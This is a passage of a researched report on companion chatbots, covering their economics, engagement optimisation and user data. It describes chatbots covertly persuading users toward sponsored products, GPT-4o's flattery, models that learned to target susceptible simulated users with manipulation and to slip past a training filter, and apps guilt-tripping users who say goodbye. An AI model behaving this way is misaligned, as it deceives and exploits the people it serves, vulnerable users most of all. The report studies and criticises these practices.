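| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

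The last column gives the percentage of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias count as zero. Only 22.3% of people noticed any bias in the openly persuasive chat, and 14.6% did when the chatbot had instructions to hide it. The warning and labels did not reliably change what people chose. Moving from a search page to a chat also made little difference, so the effect came from the instruction to persuade.

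The chatbots praised the sponsored books lavishly, but success was more closely associated with raising doubts about the other books or describing them so flatly that they sounded unappealing. Readers have trouble spotting these tactics because they may not involve any false statements.

Participants could afterwards swap their book for a dollar. Those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of real conviction. But roughly two-thirds of people in every group preferred the dollar, so the conviction can't have been very strong. Because the software picked the sponsored books at random, those books were no worse than the others, and people who chose one lost little.

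A sponsored product can also be a bad deal. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after mild encouragement from the operator. It reports that a short request to set out the options in a table worked as a defence on twelve models. This makes sense if sponsored answers work largely by neglecting the alternatives, because a table makes them harder to neglect.

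Neither experiment used a companion chatbot, and no participant had used the chatbot for a year. Salvi and colleagues say that repeated use could strengthen the effect or make people suspicious. The question already applies to general assistants, since OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026.

### One question, three answers

Suppose Dana writes to Milo: "I've slept badly since the row with my sister. A glass of wine at bedtime would help, wouldn't it?" Here are three invented answers.

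A neutral reply might be, "Wine can help you fall asleep, but it tends to disturb sleep later in the night. Regular hours usually work better. If this goes on for weeks, it's a good idea to see a doctor."

A model trained for constant warmth might write: "Oh Dana, no wonder you can't sleep after how she treated you. You deserve that glass of wine. It'll relax you and you'll sleep so much better." The sympathy is harmless, but the medical claim is misleading, and the line about her sister relies only on Dana's account. Dana could quickly look up how alcohol affects sleep, but she couldn't look up who was in the wrong.

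If a company selling a herbal sleep drink sponsored the operator, Milo might write: "Wine will probably wake you at three, love. Lots of people who lie awake worrying, like you, swear by Lullwell. You could try keeping regular hours, but that takes weeks and it's hard when you're upset." Milo gets the wine right this time, and every sentence could be true. But Milo has selected what to say in the drink's favor, fitting the recommendation to Dana's worries and giving her two reasons not to bother with the free remedy. Dana wouldn't find this problem by checking each claim. She would have to ask what Milo left out, or know about the sponsor.

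A fourth answer could open with the warm answer's sympathy and then give the neutral answer's facts. Nothing about language models prevents this, and Shi and colleagues were trying to train a model to do it. Dana would probably like this answer a little less than one that said to have the wine.

### What calibrated trust in one companion would look like

Average error rates can't show whether Dana trusts Milo too much. Researchers would have to test Milo as she uses it, with its persona, its memories of her and any instructions from sponsors. They would ask the same questions in a calm tone and an unhappy one, with and without a false belief attached. They would also need to know how often she accepts the answers without checking them. Suppose Milo is right about health 85% of the time when she is calm and 73% when she is miserable. If she accepts nine answers in ten either way, her trust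 doesn't fall when Milo is less accurate.

A stricter test would vary agreement and accuracy separately. In some weeks Milo would agree with Dana more often without being right more often, and in other weeks the reverse. Calibrated trust would stay level in the first case and rise in the second. The results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that many people would trust Milo more in the first case.

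Nguyen and colleagues point out that people over-rely on a decision aid when they accept its wrong answers, but emotional support has no wrong answers to count. They look instead for reliance that becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's own judgement. They found behaviour relevant to overreliance in 63.2% of the companion conversations they read and visible harm in 10.5%, so such behaviour is at most a warning sign.

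Dana can run some rough tests herself. She could open a fresh chat with the memory switched off and describe the quarrel as her sister would. If Milo takes the sister's side as warmly as it took hers, she can learn almost nothing from its approval about who was right. She could also ask about the wine as if for a school project, or ask for a table of remedies with their prices. Bad results would be a good reason to trust Milo less, but good results would justify only limited trust, because she can't see the operator's instructions and they may change the next day. Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of those instructions and of how the chatbot behaves under them. Such audits would have to be repeated whenever the operator changed the instructions or the model.

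## How companion chatbots make money and what that rewards

An audit can catch an operator that tells its chatbot to favour a sponsor, but it doesn't remove the operator's reason for doing so. That reason depends on where the money comes from. Most operators combine several sources, and the monthly profit from one user is roughly

profit = s + x + (a − c)h

where s is her subscription fee, x is what she spends on extras, h is the number of hours she talks, a is the advertising income per hour and c is the hourly cost of running the model. The formula leaves out staff and lawyers, but it shows that more conversation is not always good for business.

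### What each kind of payment rewards

Suppose Dana pays a flat $9.99 a month and sees no advertisements. Every extra hour with Milo then costs the operator money, so the most profitable customer is one who pays for years but writes only a few lines a day. A flat fee therefore rewards retention. If a share r of subscribers renews each month, the average subscriber stays for 1/(1 − r) months. Raising renewals from 90% to 95% doubles the average stay from 10 months to 20, and the income per subscriber from about $100 to about $200. The operator can raise renewals by making Milo better company or more painful to leave, and its accounts would not show which it had done.

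Fewer than 5% of companion app users subscribe, according to research by the ad-quality firm Deepsee.io that Rijo cites. The rest cost the operator money until it sells them something or shows them advertisements.

Paid extras include voice calls, pictures, outfits for the avatar and virtual gifts. People often buy these on impulse, so the operator gains by offering them at the right moment, and a companion's conversations contain many clues about when that is. In January 2025 three advocacy groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about Replika. They alleged that the app urged users to upgrade at emotionally or sexually charged points in a conversation, and that it sent blurred romantic pictures that led to a payment screen when tapped. The incentive exists whether or not the allegations are true. If Dana buys a call with Milo only on evenings when she feels wretched, the operator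 earns more from her bad weeks than from her good ones, though the call may still be worth the price to her.

Advertising makes longer conversations more profitable, provided that the extra ad revenue exceeds the extra cost of running them. It also rewards companies for learning about their users, since advertisers pay more to reach someone likely to buy. Some firms now place ads inside AI conversations, and Rijo reports that one of them, Kontext, raised $10 million in April 2025. But the research firm EMARKETER expects more than 80% of American AI advertising in 2026 to run next to AI content, outside the chat itself.

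A large platform can run companions at a loss. Meta, for example, makes its money from ads on Instagram and Facebook, so a character that keeps someone in the app for another ten minutes may pay for itself without charging them or mentioning a product. Since December 2025, Meta has also used people's conversations with its AI, in most of its markets, to choose the ads it shows them elsewhere. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites Jason Koebler of the news site 404 Media, who argues that companies like Meta and Google can subsidise AI from advertising in a way small companies can't. The subsidy may spare users some pushy selling, but it also lets a companion survive for years even if too few people think it is worth paying for.

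### Advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and the first ones reached American users in February. They were labelled and appeared below the answers for people on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI promised that advertisers would not influence the answers or see the conversations. It also promised not to show advertisements to users under 18 or next to sensitive subjects such as mental health, and said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

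Keeping advertisements separate from answers deals with the worst problem Salvi and colleagues found, which came from instructing the chatbot to persuade. The rule on sensitive subjects removes some of the direct profit from users' distress. But a quarrel with a sister isn't obviously a sensitive subject. Someone who comes to ChatGPT for comfort at night may also see advertisements when she plans a holiday there in the morning, so more conversations of any kind still bring more chances to sell.

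Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the test began and explained why in *The New York Times*. She expected the first advertisements to follow the company's rules, but feared that the business would create strong reasons to change those rules later, as she believes happened at Facebook. She was also concerned that people had told ChatGPT things they would never have written for an advertiser. Anthropic announced the same month that Claude would stay free of advertisements. OpenAI argues that most users don't pay, and that advertising gives them a better model than they could otherwise get. Hitzig's argument and OpenAI's can both be right. Of OpenAI's promises, the one about time spent is the hardest for outsiders to check, because it concerns what the company measures and rewards internally.

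### Character.AI's accounts

The most detailed public accounts of a companion business exist because the business failed. In 2025 Character.AI had annualised revenue of about $30 million and 20 million monthly users, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, which drew on reporting by The Information. That is about $1.50 per user per year. A premium subscription cost $9.99 a month, so even if all the revenue had come from subscribers paying full price, only about 250,000 people, or 1.25% of users, would have subscribed. Some of the revenue came from advertising, which lowers the estimate, though discounts would raise it.

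Newer figures come from a sworn declaration that the chief executive, Colin Adams, filed in the company's bankruptcy (Delaware case 26-11603) on 13 October 2026. Rijo reports that Character.AI took in about $5.3 million in August 2026, $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. The table compares the two years.

| | 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 20 million | 12 million |
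| Revenue at a yearly rate | $30 million | $64 million |
| Revenue per user per year | $1.50 | $5.30 |
| Subscribers, if all paid full price | at most 250,000 | 280,000 |
| Subscribers as a share of users | at most 1.25% | 2.3% |

The 12 million user count has no date, and a figure of over 20 million was still being cited when Pennsylvania sued the company in May 2026. Even with 20 million users, revenue per user would be about $3.20, double the earlier figure, so Character.AI had become much better at earning money from each user. On the table's figures, about one user in forty supplied more than half of its income.

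Character.ai's revenue fell far short of its costs. Bot Mutiny, relying on 404 Media's account of the declaration, reports that computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. From January to August 2026, computing cost $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month, and staff pay and benefits cost another $2.5 million a month. Those two costs alone exceeded the company's best monthly revenue by about $4 million, before any legal fees. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged its business was unsustainable even without its legal troubles.

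These numbers also allow a rough estimate of what an hour of conversation was worth. Advertising brought in $2.5 million in August, while computing cost about $7 million a month, so in the formula above a was only about a third of c. The average extra hour lost money unless it helped persuade someone to subscribe or stay subscribed. The estimate is rough because some of the computing may have gone on training, and subscribers may have seen fewer advertisements. Still, on these figures, the two hours a day that made Character.AI famous among advertisers appear to have been a net expense.

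Starting in August 2025, a bank approached about 28 potential buyers for Character.ai and obtained one proposal, which the company could not use. A second banker told the court that potential buyers were impressed by the product and its engaged users but considered the lawsuits and regulatory risk too great (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. In the auction that followed the bankruptcy, the winning bid for the app, its models and its users' accounts and chats was a little over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The whole bid works out at less than $3 per monthly user.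 Disney separately bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, without the app.

The failure shows that holding people's attention doesn't pay by itself when every minute costs money to supply. A social network can show a user one more post for almost nothing, but a chatbot has to compute each reply. That may change, since Character.AI halved its computing bill in two years while its revenue rose. Other companies report better sales. The Korean company Wrtn says its AI storytelling apps bring in more than $8 million a month, according to Osawa's *An AI Storytelling Startup is On Pace to Generate $100 Million*, though that figure is revenue, not profit. Companion apps together took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship*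 (2026).

An operator's losses are little comfort to its users. A profitable company can afford to give up some income for its users' sake, but one that loses $8 million a month may feel that it can't. As its money ran short, Character.AI introduced advertising in 2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, and moved its characters to cheaper models and hardware. The lawsuits helped the critics' cause more than the losses did, because they made harm to users expensive enough to scare off buyers.

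### Ranking replies by whether the user will answer

Revenue doesn't reach a conversation by itself. Somebody has to turn it into a number that a model can improve, and in 2023 the company behind Chai, another companion app, published an unusually frank account of doing this. The paper is *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, by Irvine, Boubert and colleagues. The method is simple:

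1. Take a large number of past conversations and label each of the chatbot's replies by what the user did next, for instance whether she kept writing or soon stopped.
2. Train a second, smaller model to predict that label from the conversation so far and the reply.
3. When a new message arrives, have the language model write several possible replies.
4. Score them all with the second model and send the one with the highest score.

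If x is the conversation so far and y is a possible reply, the app sends the y that maximises

P(user continues | x, y)

Nobody has to read the replies or decide whether they are good. Suppose Dana writes that she is going to bed early, and the model drafts two answers: "Good idea, sleep well" and "Before you go, did your sister ever apologise for Easter?" The second will probably score higher because it gives her something to answer.

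Irvine and colleagues tested the method on groups of 10,000 new users a day. Average conversation length rose by up to 70%, and retention by more than 30%. A change that large can come from differences a user would hardly notice in any one reply. If a user carries on after each reply with probability q, the conversation lasts 1/(1 − q) replies on average, which is 20 when q is 0.95. To make it 70% longer, or 34 replies, q only has to rise to about 0.97.

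The rise in retention counts somewhat in the method's favour, because people who feel badly treated can stop coming back. Replies that continue a conversation are often better replies, and the models of that time could be very dull. But the label is the same whether a user stays because she is enjoying herself or because she can't bring herself to leave, so a developer would need another measurement to tell the two apart.

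### Fifteen generations at Meta

Chai's method chose among a language model's replies without changing the model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a more thorough method that Meta's researchers used to improve the models behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They started from Llama 3.1 and produced fifteen generations of models. In each round, they selected conversations from company testers and real users, and trained scoring models to estimate which replies would engage people. They then trained the language model to score higher, checked the result offline, and gave promising versions to a random share of users for seven days. The new conversations were used in the next round, which is why they call the process a flywheel.

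Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of the eight new models that Meta deployed did better than the model they were compared with. The best results were a rise of 8.8% in the breadth of engagement, roughly how many people used the characters, and 19.4% in its depth, or how much they used them. The share of the time that the models followed a character's instructions also rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, which users who want a character to stay in role would see as an improvement.

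Manipulation can't explain all of the rise in engagement, and the published figures don't show how much of it came from better characters. The length of the tests is a bigger concern. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the appeal of a warm chatbot faded over four weeks while sadness at losing it grew, and a seven-day test is too short to catch much of either change. A company that picks its models by weekly results could unknowingly favour those with worse long-term effects.

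### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Training a chatbot on users' approval can go wrong even if nobody measures how long they spend chatting. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users had posted examples of its absurd flattery, including praise for someone who said they had stopped taking their medication.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy to weigh against the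 favourable results, and the company released the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *The New York Times* in November 2025 that the version had also done well internally because users were more likely to return to it each day.

When OpenAI released a flattering model to hundreds of millions of people, ChatGPT carried no advertisements and the company lost money on heavy users with flat subscriptions, so it had little financial reason to want more flattery or longer chats. The model flattered users because its developers had rewarded what users approved of in the moment. Changing how a company makes money therefore won't be enough to prevent flattery if the company still judges its models by that approval.

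The episode also counts against the most cynical view of operators. OpenAI found the problem within days, reversed the update even though doing so hurt its reputation somewhat, and published an explanation. But the problem was easier to find because the flattery was so crude and widespread that users could laugh about it together in public. A model that flattered only a few people would have been harder to catch.

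### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested that possibility in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models to earn good ratings from users simulated by other language models. The settings included therapy-like conversations, advice on personal decisions and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when that earned better ratings. One told a simulated recovering addict, who was struggling to get through his working week, to take a small dose of methamphetamine.

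In the most worrying version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation. The models learned to recognise those users from what they wrote and to manipulate them, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. Simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose that a manipulative reply earns one point from a susceptible user and loses one from anybody else, and that an honest reply earns nothing either way. Manipulating everyone then scores

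0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.96

per user on average, while manipulating only the susceptible scores +0.02. Training that pushes the average upwards will favour the second policy if the model can tell the users apart. No one has to intend it, and the average rating gives no warning, because it goes up.

Spot checks are weak protection too. If reviewers read 50 randomly chosen conversations, each with a different user, there is a 36% chance that none involves a susceptible user. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations during training. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, and the models sometimes learned subtler manipulation that got past the filter.

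The researchers invented the users, made them susceptible, and had them show it in the text. The 2% is also an assumption of the experiment, not an estimate of how many companion users are vulnerable. The researchers trained the models on the users' feedback much more directly than a careful company would. Sharma and colleagues found no such drift in one of the scoring models used for Claude, though they did not train a new model using it. Williams and colleagues show that a model can learn from ordinary ratings to single people out, but nobody outside the companies knows whether any commercial companion has done so.

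### How companion apps answer a goodbye

The best evidence about finished products comes from how they respond when a user tries to leave. Julian De Freitas and two co-authors audited six popular apps for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). A language model played the user, chatted for a while and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. The researchers recorded how often the companion answered with an emotional appeal to stay.

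| App | Farewells that met with an emotional appeal |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

On the first five apps, companions tried to keep the user from leaving after an average of 37.4% of goodbyes. Some complained that the user was leaving too soon, or hinted at something they would miss, such as a new photo. Others made the user feel guilty, pressed them with questions or carried on as if they hadn't said goodbye. In role-play, a few described grabbing the user by the arm. Flourish, a well-being app, never used any of these tactics, which shows that a companion app can work without them.

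De Freitas and his co-authors then ran four experiments with a total of about 3,300 American adults. In the chat experiments, participants said goodbye to a chatbot that answered either plainly or with one of these tactics. The most effective tactic led to up to 14 times as many messages after the goodbye as a plain answer did, a multiple that is so large partly because people who get a plain answer send almost nothing afterwards. Some people stayed out of curiosity and others because they were angry and wanted to object, but enjoyment did not explain the effect.

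The last experiment measured harm to the brand. People who saw the manipulative farewells found the app more manipulative, were more inclined to stop using it and to criticize it to others, and thought the company was at greater risk of lawsuits. Needy and coercive messages did the most damage. However, participants were stating their intentions about a chatbot they had only just encountered. Someone who has used the app for two years might be touched by a plea that would annoy a new user, and might also be harmed most by it.

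Such farewells look like a mistake for an operator that relies on subscriptions, because they add messages that cost money and put renewals at risk. They can look worthwhile if the company sells advertising, or if its dashboard shows minutes per session but not the reasons people give for cancelling. If guilt and coercion drive users away while curiosity does the operator less harm, a company that tests its farewells carefully will tend to keep the hint about a photo and drop the line about grabbing the user's arm. The remaining farewells would be less offensive and perhaps more effective.

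Chai's rate in the table is hard to explain by incentives alone. Its developers had published a method for prolonging conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics. The company may have changed its method since 2023, or a model that predicts whether a user will continue may have most of its effect long before the user says goodbye.

### Did anyone intend it?

A companion chatbot might plead with a user who says goodbye for several reasons. An engineer might have written the behaviour into its instructions, or training on continued conversations might have favoured it without anyone intending that. The language model could also have picked it up from fiction, in which lovers often beg each other to stay. On Character.AI, where users write personas, some have presumably asked for a clingy boyfriend. The audit recorded what the companions wrote, and the transcripts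 would look alike whichever of these was the cause.

Proof of intent would have to come from inside the company, such as an instruction to discourage users from leaving or a manager's message requesting one. The work on Chai, Meta and the six apps contains no such evidence. Chai and Meta wrote openly about trying to raise engagement, but nearly every business wants people to enjoy its product enough to return. The charge against them would be that they pursued engagement, which can rise for bad reasons, without checking why it rose.

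Dana is affected the same way whether a person or a training run put the guilt into Milo's goodbye. The difference matters for blame, but perhaps less than operators would like. A company that has read the study of farewells and has the means to test its own app, but chooses not to, can't plead ignorance for long. If it does test the app, finds that the new version makes lonely users stay up later and less happily, and releases that version anyway, the effect is no longer an accident. OpenAI's conduct over GPT-4o is easier to forgive because it reversed the update once the harm was obvious, but some of its testers had noticed something earlier, which counts against it.

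Companies could find out quite easily what causes the pleading farewells. They could run the same persona with and without its instructions about affection, and with and without the engagement training, and count them in each version. If the farewells disappeared only without the engagement training, that training would be the cause. If they appeared in every version, the model had probably learned them from stories.

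### The records that would settle it

Critics say operators profit from users' dependence, while defenders say they profit from pleasing users. Outsiders can't settle the question because the published figures are totals. Character.AI's declaration gives one month's subscription income, but not whether it came from contented users who chatted for ten minutes a day or from users who had tried to stop.

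An operator could find out whether its business depends on users who are doing badly by surveying a random sample every few months and matching the answers to hours and payments. The survey would ask whether users were glad of the time they spent with the companion and whether they had tried to cut down. Suppose 10% of users had tried to cut down and failed. The business would depend on them if they supplied half the revenue, whatever the company's values, but not if they supplied about 10%.

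Records of product tests are even more useful, since they show what the company chose when it knew the results. Companies with large apps constantly test different versions on random groups of users and keep the results. Investigators would want to see which versions raised engagement and how cancellations, complaints and night-time use changed in the same groups. They should ask for separate results for the heaviest and most distressed users, because Williams and colleagues showed how an average can hide them. The rejected versions matter too. If an operator has several times rejected a version that raised engagement because users seemed worse off, it has good evidence that it doesn't simply choose whatever makes the most money.

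Few tests run long enough to show slow effects. To measure those, an operator would have to keep a random group of users on a version without engagement training for six months or a year, then compare their well-being and spending with everyone else's. If people on the ordinary version spent more and were no worse off, defenders would have a strong reply to the charge of exploitation. If they spent more and were lonelier, the extra spending would show how much the operator gains per user from the paradox Muldoon and Parke describe.

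Regulators can demand some of this. Rijo notes that in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI's maker, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots and how they make money from engagement. A company would reveal more by listing every change it made to its chatbot over two years, how each affected revenue and struggling users, and whether it kept the change. A list of revenue sources would add little to what the bankruptcy has already made public.

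## What companion apps collect and who can obtain it

An operator already stores the conversations that could show whether it profits from unhappy users. Suppose Dana writes to the chatbot Milo, "I've been drinking every night since Easter. Please don't tell anyone," and Milo answers that it never would. Several copies of the message may soon exist, all outside Milo's control.

### From message to archive

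Dana's phone encrypts the message on its way to the operator, so a stranger on the same wifi can't read it. The operator can, because its model needs the unencrypted text to answer, and it usually keeps that text. Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) explains that each chat is linked to the user's profile and to metadata such as her IP address, which identifies her internet connection and roughly where she is.

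The app may also save a short note, such as "drinks nightly since Easter", in its memory database. This second copy has its own controls. In ChatGPT, for instance, deleting a conversation doesn't delete any memory saved from it, so the user has to delete that separately.

Software can also work out things Dana never wrote. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer facts such as each person's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. One clue was a mention of a "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. A year of conversations with Milo would contain many more clues.

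Most of what operators are known to infer about companion users concerns safety and age. Character.AI gave risk scores to users it had flagged, and the scores were part of the data it put up for sale. A score can be kept longer than the conversation it was based on. Under Anthropic's 2025 terms, the company could keep a conversation that broke its rules for up to two years, and the score from its safety software for up to seven. Operators have good reason to look for signs that a user is suicidal, but on a role-play app the despair that triggers a flag may be a character's, and someone who later sees only the score can't tell whether it was.

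Employees and contractors also read some conversations. *Business Insider* reported in August 2025 that contractors hired to rate replies from Meta's AI often saw users' names, phone numbers and intimate details. Google warns Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. OpenAI said in 2025 that when its systems detect a user planning to harm others, trained staff read the conversation and may contact the police.

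The operator may then train a model on Dana's message. OpenAI and Anthropic let users opt out of this. Character.AI told the bankruptcy court that users in the UK and the EU can opt out, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), so if Dana were American, she would not have had that choice. A model is unlikely to repeat her exact sentence to a stranger, because models mostly memorise text that is distinctive or repeated. But once training has altered the weights, nobody can simply delete her contribution.

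Character.AI's sale includes 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure, according to The News International. Many of the suppliers may never see chats in readable form, but users have no practical way to find out which ones do.

Courts can also order companies to keep users' chats and hand them over. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted. The order to keep new chats ended that September. The court later made OpenAI give the newspapers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations from users who had no part in the dispute, with identifying details removed. American courts generally protect what patients tell psychotherapists, but they recognise no such privilege for what users tell companion chatbots.

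Deleting a message therefore means different things for different copies. The company rules in this table are those of 2025.

| Copy | What Dana can do about it |
|---|---|
| Chat history | Delete it; OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to erase the chat from its systems |
| Saved memory | Delete it separately, if the app lets her see it |
| Copy chosen for human review | Often nothing; Google keeps reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them |
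| Model trained on the chat | Refuse future training, where the operator allows it |
| Copy kept for a court case | Nothing, until the court releases it |
| Copy passed to a buyer | Ask the buyer, whose duties depend on the law and the terms of sale |

Dana's sister is in a worse position. Milo's database may hold a year of stories that Dana told about her while angry with her. Her sister has no account to delete and probably doesn't know the stories exist.

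### Advertising based on conversations

On 16 December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose which advertisements they see. The conversations also affect the posts it recommends on its other services. Meta gave the example of a user who chats about hiking and then sees advertisements for hiking boots. It initially excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea. Elsewhere, users could adjust their advertising preferences, but they could keep their chats from being used this way only by not talking to the AI.

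Meta promised not to use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership for advertising. That list might cover Dana's drinking, but it doesn't include loneliness or a quarrel with a sister. Someone who never mentions her health may still say that she can't face the weekend alone, which could interest a dating service or a travel company.

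There is no public evidence that Meta targets people with advertisements because its AI has identified them as lonely. But similar suspicions arose in 2017, when *The Australian* published details of a leaked Facebook document, prepared for an advertiser, about identifying moments when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state.

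Character.AI told the court that it does not share the content of chats for advertising. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* notes that this statement covers only sharing. An operator could keep the chats to itself and still use them to decide which advertisements to show. Nothing public shows that Character.AI did this, but a user who read the statement quickly would probably think it ruled this out.

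### Mozilla's review and what came after

In February 2024, the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published the best-known survey of these practices, *Romantic AI Chatbots Don't Have Your Privacy at Heart*, by Jen Caltrider, Misha Rykov and Zoë MacDonald. They reviewed eleven apps, including Replika and Chai, and put a privacy warning on all of them. Ten of the apps might share or sell personal data. About half did not let users delete their data, and several accepted passwords as weak as "1".

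The most quoted figure was an average of 2,663 trackers per app in a minute of use. Trackers are pieces of code that send information about a device or its use to other companies. One app, Romantic AI, had 24,354, and the next highest had 955. If the average covers all eleven apps, the other ten averaged about 490, which is still a lot for a private conversation but far fewer than the overall average suggests for a typical app.

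Mozilla's finding on sharing was based on what companies allowed themselves to do, and a company may never use a right it reserves. A tracker also does not necessarily transmit the text of a chat. Replika's maker responded that it had never sold user data or supported advertising. The review was good evidence that users had little protection, but much weaker evidence of what had happened to their conversations.

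Since then, companies have openly adopted some of the uses that Mozilla warned about. Meta uses people's AI chats to choose which ads to show them, and ChatGPT and Character.AI both carry advertising. Italy has fined Replika's maker. Mozilla's percentages are nearly three years old, however, and can't show whether the eleven apps have improved.

A later leak illustrates one danger described in the review. In August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews found that the maker of two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left a server exposed without a password. It held more than 43 million messages and over 600,000 images and videos from about 400,000 users. The data did not list users' names, but it did include IP addresses and device identifiers, which a blackmailer could try to match with other leaks. Strangers could have taken the conversations, but Cybernews did not show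 that anyone did.

### Twenty-one million accounts at auction

Unlike leaked chats, Character.AI's conversations went up for sale openly, under a judge's supervision, after its parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) pointed out that week that Disney's bid for a licence to some of the company's technology excluded users' data, so any sale of the chats would be to another buyer.

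On 27 October the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman. The ombudsman is an independent expert who tells the court how a sale would affect users' privacy and how to limit the damage. Two days later, 39 states and the District of Columbia backed the request, complaining that the company had not made clear that its whole platform might be for sale (Rijo, 2026, *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*). The judge, Brendan Shannon, at first only encouraged the company to accept an ombudsman. He later ordered the appointment, and the US Trustee chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy specialist, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* by Ally Nguyen of Oregon's justice department (2026).

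The states had also set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its data. The company's template for a sale contract, filed on 5 November, contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of the company's liabilities. Character.AI asked to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, calling the information "commercially sensitive" (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The judge made disclosure a condition of approving the opening bid, and the backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves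 of Child Data*).

Much of the alarm stems from the signed contract. In it, Character.AI made statements to the buyer about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators, but those statements expire when the sale closes. The sale depends on a court order that lets the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" and protects the buyer from claims over earlier conversations. The buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules that would apply after closing, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

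Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale on 23 November. The data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million that belonged to minors. It included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with characters posing as therapists and doctors. The attorneys general argued that the buyer could ignore requests to delete data, or pass the data on without telling users or the court. They wanted the court to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale. They also noted that the only employee the buyer had to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer, although the company had told the court it had no ties to the buyer.

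Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a total bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Character.AI announced the result on 2 December and said the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or associated data. Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026) presents this as a change from the original plan, made after the states objected. The cash offer still more than doubled, which suggests that the buyer did not mainly want the children's accounts.

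That promise covers only minors' accounts, but the states asked for protection of all chats that users wrote as minors. A nineteen-year-old's adult account may contain what she told a "therapist" at sixteen. The company also counts an account as a minor's only if it knows or estimates that the owner is a minor, so the sale may still include the chats of some children who claimed to be adults.

As of 5 December, the court had not approved the sale. If the judge approves it after the hearing on 7 and 8 December, the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

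### Did the policy allow it?

Character.AI's legal argument is stronger than most headlines suggest. American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information only if the company's privacy policy in effect on the day of the bankruptcy filing prohibited the transfer. Congress added the rule in 2005, partly because Toysmart, an online toy shop, had promised never to share its customers' details and then tried to sell them when it failed. If a sale would break the policy, an ombudsman has to review it and the court has to approve it. Character.AI argued that its policy permitted the transfer, so the restriction did not apply and the law did not require an ombudsman.

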